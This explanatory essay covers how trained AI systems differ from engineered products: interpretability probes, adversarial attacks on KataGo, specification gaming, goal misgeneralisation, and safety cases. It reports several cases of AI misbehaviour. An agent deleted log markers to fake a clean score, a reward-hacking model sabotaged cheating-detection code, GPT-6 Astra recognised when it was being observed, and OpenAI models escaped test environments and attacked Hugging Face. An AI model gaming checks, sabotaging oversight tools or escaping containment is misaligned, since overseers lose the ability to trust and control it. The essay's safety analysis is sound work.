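Researchers can now identify some of the concepts represented inside a large language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates how the activity in a layer affects the model's chance of producing each word in its vocabulary, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. This gives a short list of words. When Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the list included "spider", which was in neither the question nor the answer. According to Anthropic's summary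 of the paper, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the answer changed from 8 to 6 when researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". This is good evidence that Claude used the pattern to reach its answer. However, such patterns make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude lost nearly all its ability to reason in several steps but still wrote fluently, so much of its processing doesn't depend on them. The lens is also approximate. In its basic form it finds only concepts that match a single vocabulary entry, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

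### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people might not. They selected them as follows:

1. They chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something about these positions that the weaker one had not.
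2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They looked for a list of weights $\mathbf{v}$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that gave the chosen line at least as high a score at every step:

$$\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}_t^{\text{chosen}} \ge \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}_t^{\text{rejected}}$$

3. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in such positions, trained it on some examples, and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
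4. They compared the network's activity on 17,184 positions from human games with its activity on as many from AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately. This eliminated another 27.1% of those that were left.

About 17 of every thousand candidates would pass both filters. The last filter is a rough test of novelty, because some players may know a concept that rarely appears in human games.

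Four grandmasters took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved a set of puzzles, with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's move for the same puzzles, along with some of the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues give the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

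| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn into attacking it, then retreated. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king, and in one continuation this lets White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead. The grandmaster had made the natural move, which was to put the bishop straight on the square it would retreat to. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever", and went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two.

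The grandmasters had to work out the concepts from examples, as a network does, because nobody explained them in words. They may therefore have acquired some of AlphaZero's skill without being able to describe it. Schut and colleagues did try to describe the concepts by measuring how they related to familiar ones. The bishop concept, for instance, was related to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

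The study had only four players, and the fourth improved by only one puzzle. It also had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles. The final puzzles may have been easier than the first, or the players may have got better at guessing what AlphaZero would do. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but chose another. One concept, involving gaining space while behind in material, seems not to have been learned at all. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. The study is reasonable evidence that strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's network, but it does not show how much of the network's knowledge people could learn.

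### How to beat a superhuman Go program

A player that wins nearly all its games can still have serious weaknesses if its usual opponents never find them. Wang and colleagues searched for weaknesses in KataGo by training another program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary learned from its own moves in their games, while KataGo did not learn. The adversary also used KataGo's network during its search to predict how KataGo would reply. An untrained program would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo, so the researchers trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo first and then against stronger ones.

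The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which let the adversary end the game while it was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A new adversary trained against the corrected version of KataGo found a more interesting weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring, too late to save it.

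The method also worked against the original KataGo, without the rule about passing:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but it is not a practical solution, because 10 million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

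Training the adversary took only 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human amateurs, but those amateurs beat the adversary. No rating scale that gives each player a single number can represent all three results.

People can copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a professional a win against anyone. Other people have used the method against several other strong programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

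### What KataGo had not learned

KataGo must have learned a way of judging whether a group of stones is safe that works for the shapes it usually met in self-play but fails for large rings. A person who understands when a group is safe can apply that concept to rings too, and beginners learn to do so easily. Someone who watched KataGo beat professionals would naturally conclude that it had the same concept, because in ordinary games it plays as a person with that concept would.

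Average results can easily hide such a difference. If a ring like this decides one game in 10,000, a program could misjudge every such game and still be right about the other 99.99%. A probe tested on ordinary positions could miss the problem for the same reason, since it might predict the safety of common groups very accurately.

Finding the failure helped researchers decide which parts of the network to examine. Wang and colleagues compared a position containing a ring with the same position after one stone was changed to break it. The network's activity was similar until layer 26, where a few groups of units responded very differently. Later training against the attack changed the same units, which suggests they are connected with the weakness.

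### Three attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its practice games started from such positions. The old adversary soon almost never won. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against a May 2023 version of KataGo, and it then won 47% of its games against that version running 4,096 simulations per move.

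Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In each case they trained new adversaries after the defence was in place. All the results below are for a defender with 65,536 simulations per move:

| Defence | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| KataGo's practice from ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% |
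| A transformer instead of a convolutional network | 78% |

Practice from known positions also did not prevent a different kind of mistake. Another adversary got a December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needed to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position prohibited it. This adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but did much worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

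In the alternating method, the defender trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved defender. After nine rounds, the defender could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the final one still often beat it. The rings varied in size, position and the stones inside them. Human players would find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the defender did not generalise well from one to another.

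The defence did help against a new adversary that had never played the earlier defenders. This adversary won 81% of its games when the defender used 512 simulations, but only 4% when the defender used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues therefore made attacks take more resources and made some of them less effective, but could not prevent them altogether.

A convolutional layer looks at small patches of the board, which might explain why the program misjudged large rings, so the researchers tried a transformer instead. They trained the new network entirely by self-play and estimated that, with enough search, it reached the level of the best human players, but it had the same weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against the new program when that program used 512 simulations per move.

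Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot will not exploit it, so neither side learns to protect its rings. They did not test this directly. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's league, or finding ways to discover attacks with less computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, which limited how many different attacks the defender could learn to resist.

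## How does engineering the process differ from engineering the product?

The only way to repair KataGo's blind spot for large rings was to retrain the network, because no person had written a faulty part that engineers could correct directly. Bridges are usually easier to repair. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000, it swayed sideways under the crowd and closed two days later. Engineers measured how people's footsteps added to the sway, calculated how much damping would stop it, and fitted dampers. The bridge reopened in 2002 without the sway.

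| | A bridge or a sorting program | A training process |
|---|---|---|
| What people specify | The parts and how they fit together | The starting system, the tasks, the score and the learning rule |
| What they leave open | Minor details | How the product does its job |
| How they check correctness | Calculation or proof, then tests | Tests on samples, probes and deliberate attacks |
| How they repair a fault | Find the faulty part and change it | Change the training, run it again and retest |
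| What they can predict beforehand | The load it will carry, or the result for any input | Average error, roughly, but few particular abilities |

A sorting program is correct if it outputs exactly the items it was given, in order. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those it has already sorted. If the first $k$ items are in order, then after the next step the first $k+1$ are too. This shows that it sorts lists of any length, including those nobody will ever try. A network that has learned sorting from examples may get a million test lists right, but that is weak evidence that it can sort a list ten times as long as any in its training.

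The table makes the contrast a little too neat. The Millennium Bridge's designers had not foreseen the sway, and large handwritten programs are full of faults that nobody predicted. Some results of training, on the other hand, are quite predictable. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it fitted a curve

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

to the final errors $L$ of much smaller models, where $C$ is the amount of computation and $b$ is negative, so that the error falls as computation rises. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's own error from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But average error doesn't determine which abilities a model will have. On one reasoning task, models had been getting worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

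### What the engineer controls

Training helps when a specification is too long to write or beyond the reach of introspection, but someone still has to specify the training. The engineer can choose:

- The seed: everything that exists before the process starts. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made their first hyperagent very simple, with two tools and a single call to the language model for each answer, so as not to narrow the search.
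- The objective: the number that the process tries to raise.
- The tasks: what the system practises on, and in what order.
- The verifier: what it checks, and how strictly.
- The selection rule: which versions survive, and which of them the process changes next.
- Computation: how large the system is and how many attempts it gets.
- The stopping point: when training ends, and which version people keep.

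Strictly speaking, the first objective and the first tasks belong to the seed, but they are listed separately because people can change them during a run and because either can go wrong while everything else is fine. All seven items affect the product only indirectly, so two kinds of error are possible. The engineer may write down an objective that differs from what she wants, or the system may learn to pursue something other than the objective she wrote down.

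### When the score is not the goal

The first error leads to specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its author did not intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects such stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. One concerns GenProg, a system that repairs software by making random edits and keeping the versions that pass more tests. Its users gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same items as the input.

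In another case, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of jointed blocks and scored each by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for creatures that walked or wriggled, but he got tall, stiff ones that scored well by falling over, because the fall moved them quickly for a few seconds. Some somersaulted on the way down and so got further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle on the ground before measuring its speed.

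More computation makes such results more likely. Suppose that one random change in a thousand opens up a shortcut that scores higher than any honest solution. The chance of finding it within $n$ changes is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

which is about 1% for ten changes, 10% for a hundred and 99% for five thousand. An engineer who tries out her scoring method in a short run may therefore see nothing wrong with it.

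The Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed a score. The language model inside its agents sometimes generated false reports of having run tests, so the researchers had the system try to reduce them. They detected the false reports with software that looked for certain markers in the log of each agent's actions. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, while the false reports continued. The researchers discovered this by reading the agent's code and the history of its changes, which they could not have done if the trick had been in a network's weights.

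### When the system learns a different goal

An objective can be exactly right and still not determine what a system learns to pursue. Goal misgeneralisation means that a system stays competent in new situations but uses its competence for a goal other than the one it trained on. (A robot that just falls over on an unfamiliar floor is an ordinary failure, because it has lost its competence too.)

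*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and his colleagues, contains what is now the standard example. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, which was what they wanted it to do. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

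During training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward on every level. More training on such levels would not have separated the two goals, so the network's inductive bias determined which one it learned. The network ignored the coin much less often when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. This fix is easy for someone who has already noticed the difference between the two goals, but in a system that does thousands of jobs, nobody can list every pair of goals that happen to coincide.

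In the 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point, it also began to misbehave in situations that had little to do with passing tests. When they asked it to work on software for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time, although nobody had rewarded sabotage. Further training in ordinary conversation made it behave well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked on longer tasks with tools.

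When the researchers changed the training instructions to say that this sort of cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly did not misbehave elsewhere. So a system can learn different lessons from nearly the same actions and rewards. The reward was also faulty, and the researchers had chosen tasks they knew the model could cheat on, so this isn't a pure case of goal misgeneralisation.

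### "Grown, not crafted"

A central idea in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is that modern AIs are "grown, not crafted". Engineers understand the training procedure but not the billions of numbers it produces, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that engineers cannot choose what a system will end up wanting. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 2*, adds that AIs run as code but violate many assumptions people make about handcrafted software.

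Software engineers had talked about growing programs before. In 1986 Frederick Brooks (not the roboticist who replied to Sutton) argued that large programs had become too complicated to specify accurately in advance. He advised programmers to grow them by getting a small version running and adding to it bit by bit. People still wrote every addition and could go back and read it, whereas a trained network contains no such text.

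Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that makes training environments for AI, object that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of the evidence its title leads readers to expect. Their objection is to the book's case for catastrophe, and its description of training as growth is easier to defend. For example, the four AlphaZero networks differed in how they answered the Ruy Lopez, even though they all came from the same code.

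Another reply is that the description is accurate but no reason for alarm, since people have long managed processes whose products they can test but not derive.

Engineering the process is most like breeding. Cattle breeders raised milk yields for centuries by choosing good parents, without knowing which genes were responsible. Lehman and colleagues describe engineering by simulated evolution as "directed digital breeding". Breeders have also chosen objectives that left out something important. They selected meat chickens for fast growth and got birds whose legs often can't carry them properly. But a calf differs only slightly from its parents and takes years to produce calves of its own, so a breeder has time to notice a bad trait. AI companies may release several new models in a year, and each can do things that the last could not.

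Drug discovery relies more on formal tests. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. If none of the $n$ patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true rate $p$ is unlikely to be above the value at which such luck would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{and so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 patients, the limit is about one in a thousand. The calculation needs no theory of how the drug works, but it assumes that later patients resemble those in the trial and that the pill acts the same way at home as in the clinic.

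Control engineers can even give guarantees about systems they know only roughly. Suppose that the temperature of a tank is wrong by $x$ degrees, that without help the error would be multiplied by $a$ every minute, and that a controller removes $k$ times the present error. Then

$$x_{t+1} = (a - k)\,x_t$$

and the error dies away if $a - k$ is between −1 and 1. With $k = 1$, this works for any $a$ between 0 and 2, so the engineer doesn't have to know $a$ exactly. She does have to know its range, and she needs a thermometer that measures what she cares about. Nobody has a comparable range for how a network will behave in new situations, or a reliable instrument for measuring its goals.

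These comparisons show that people can safely use a product they cannot derive, but all of them depend on the product behaving the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

### Products that recognise a test

In ordinary engineering, a product can pass a test without working the same way in use. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to American regulators. Researchers discovered the excess by measuring the exhaust during normal driving.

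Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but Lehman and colleagues' collection includes a case in which similar behavior evolved without anyone designing it. Charles Ofria was studying small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate, and he wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. He tested every mutant separately and removed any that copied faster than its parent, but speeds in the main population eventually rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and mutants had evolved that did not copy when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main population.

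Ofria changed the test so that its inputs were as random as those in the main population. Some programs then used the random numbers to speed up only part of the time, so some of them passed by luck. He solved the problem by tracking each line of descent in the main population and removing any program that became faster than its ancestors. The programs were far too simple to understand what a test is, but those that behaved differently in the test survived more often, which was enough for the behavior to evolve.

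A little arithmetic shows how badly this can mislead a tester. Suppose that a system misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. These are the results of 3,000 tests:

| Share of tests it recognises | Failures to expect | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | Practically zero |
| 95% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |

If the tester saw no failures and reasoned as she would in a drug trial, she would conclude that the failure rate was probably below one in a thousand. The real rate is ten times that. More tests of the same kind would help only slowly.

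The problem already seems to affect real models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In one of the company's safety tests, the share of bad outcomes fell from 18.8% with the previous model to 3.4% with Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But in tests of its ability to evade oversight, Astra began to recognise when researchers were watching it and adapted its explanations to the study. The lower figure is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a model that could not tell when it was being watched, although this doesn't prove that Astra misbehaved more when nobody was watching.

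### Safety cases for training

A developer who cannot fully trust tests of the finished model can look for evidence in how it was made. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI, covering decisions to develop a system as well as to release it.

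*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how a developer might argue from the way a system was trained that it is safe to use. In training, two AI systems debate the answer to a question, and a human judge's decision determines their rewards. The developer then has to show that the system has become good at debating, that being good at debating makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that its users can tolerate a few errors. The second claim is the hardest to support with evidence, because the developer has to rule out goal misgeneralisation. A system that learned to convince the judge might do as well in training as one that learned to be honest.

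AI companies' safety rules long focused on release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, but required them during development only at the next level, "Critical". In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, causing harm before any release. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models.

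卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure in detail:

1. The team in charge of the run writes a safety case that covers how it trains the model to behave, how it isolates it and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from outside the team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
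4. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time during training, the run stops automatically.
5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company starts a plan for pausing every affected run.
6. After a serious incident, researchers repeat or alter parts of the training to find the cause, and the company publishes what they learned.

Several of the guidelines address the problems described above. Developers should find and repair tasks that a model can game, so that training does not reward gaming. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set limits beyond which a run may not go ahead. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out whatever would lose marks, so people could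 learn less from reading it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases a "north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

Safeguards slow AI development and require more computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays" from the stricter security it had introduced over the summer, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it intended to release. Monitoring added about 20% to the computation used by the systems it monitored. After another agent got past the company's network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. By November the company was using safety cases, and it acknowledged in *Managing frontier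 AI risk* (2026) that its requirements slow down releases.

The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the proposal would be a huge improvement if OpenAI followed through, but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about its reliance on listing individual risks. A list can show that developers have dealt with the failures they thought of, but Ofria had not thought of the way his programs got around his test. Zvi also wanted people at more than one level of the company to have a veto, and attempted misbehavior to count as an incident even if something stopped it.

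It also matters who judges the case. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which reprints a New York Times investigation. A veto might have helped those employees, but the proposal gives it only to senior leaders, who are under the same pressure to release on time.

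Outside reviewers are a partial answer. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, one of which, Apollo Research, will examine the claim that training did not reward models for secretly working against their developers. Few outsiders have had the access needed to check a claim like this about the training process. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be left out of the published report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi considered the reviewers well chosen but thought their access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

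A careful company can also lose ground to a careless one. OpenAI gave this as a reason for common standards when it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, as reported in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before they built models beyond each threshold. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the pieces of a text the probabilities $P_1, \dots, P_N$, its perplexity is

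$$2^{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i}}$$

so a model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower is better. Perplexity has the advantage of being one of the few things about a large model that developers can forecast before they train it. However, it does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, is hard to compare between companies, and comes from code that outsiders can't check, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal also left open who would enforce the limits.

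### Co-improvement

Safety cases let people approve or stop a training run, but AI systems could still do all the research between those decisions. Weston and Foerster (2025) argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that companies should stop aiming for AI that improves itself without people and instead aim for AI that is good at doing AI research with people. People and AI would together choose problems, design experiments and tests, and find out why something failed.

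They argue that this approach would be faster because AI isn't yet good enough to do the whole job, and people and AI have different strengths. They point out that past advances, such as large sets of labelled images and the networks that learned from them, took researchers much work and many wrong turns. They also argue that it would be safer because people could correct the direction at every step, whereas a system working alone might pursue a version of "solving AI" that leaves out what people need. They note that Silver and Sutton themselves say their plan for learning from experience gives people "fewer opportunities" to intervene.

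To get such systems, developers would have to build tests of how well an AI collaborates on research, then train for high scores on them. A system could game this objective too, for instance by agreeing too readily with its human partner. Weston and Foerster present no experiment that compares the two approaches, so the claim about speed is a prediction. Whether it holds also depends on how capable AI is at the time. If people keep doing work that takes a fifth of the time today, the whole project can go at most five times as fast, however fast the AI does the rest. Keeping people involved therefore slows the project more, relative to full automation, as the AI improves.

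Zvi makes a related objection in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, though he was writing about OpenAI's plans. He expects people to take the human out of the loop as soon as the human contributes nothing, because competitors who do so will get ahead. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. Foerster also co-wrote *Hyperagents*, which aims to make the improvement procedure depend less on people.

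OpenAI took a similar position on full automation in September 2026. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely. It also warned that people may struggle to monitor or direct research that AI increasingly carries out. A researcher who can no longer follow the work can still approve each step, but her approval would slow the research without making it much safer. Weston and Foerster's answer is that the collaboration should also make people better at research, but nobody has measured how long that could keep them useful.
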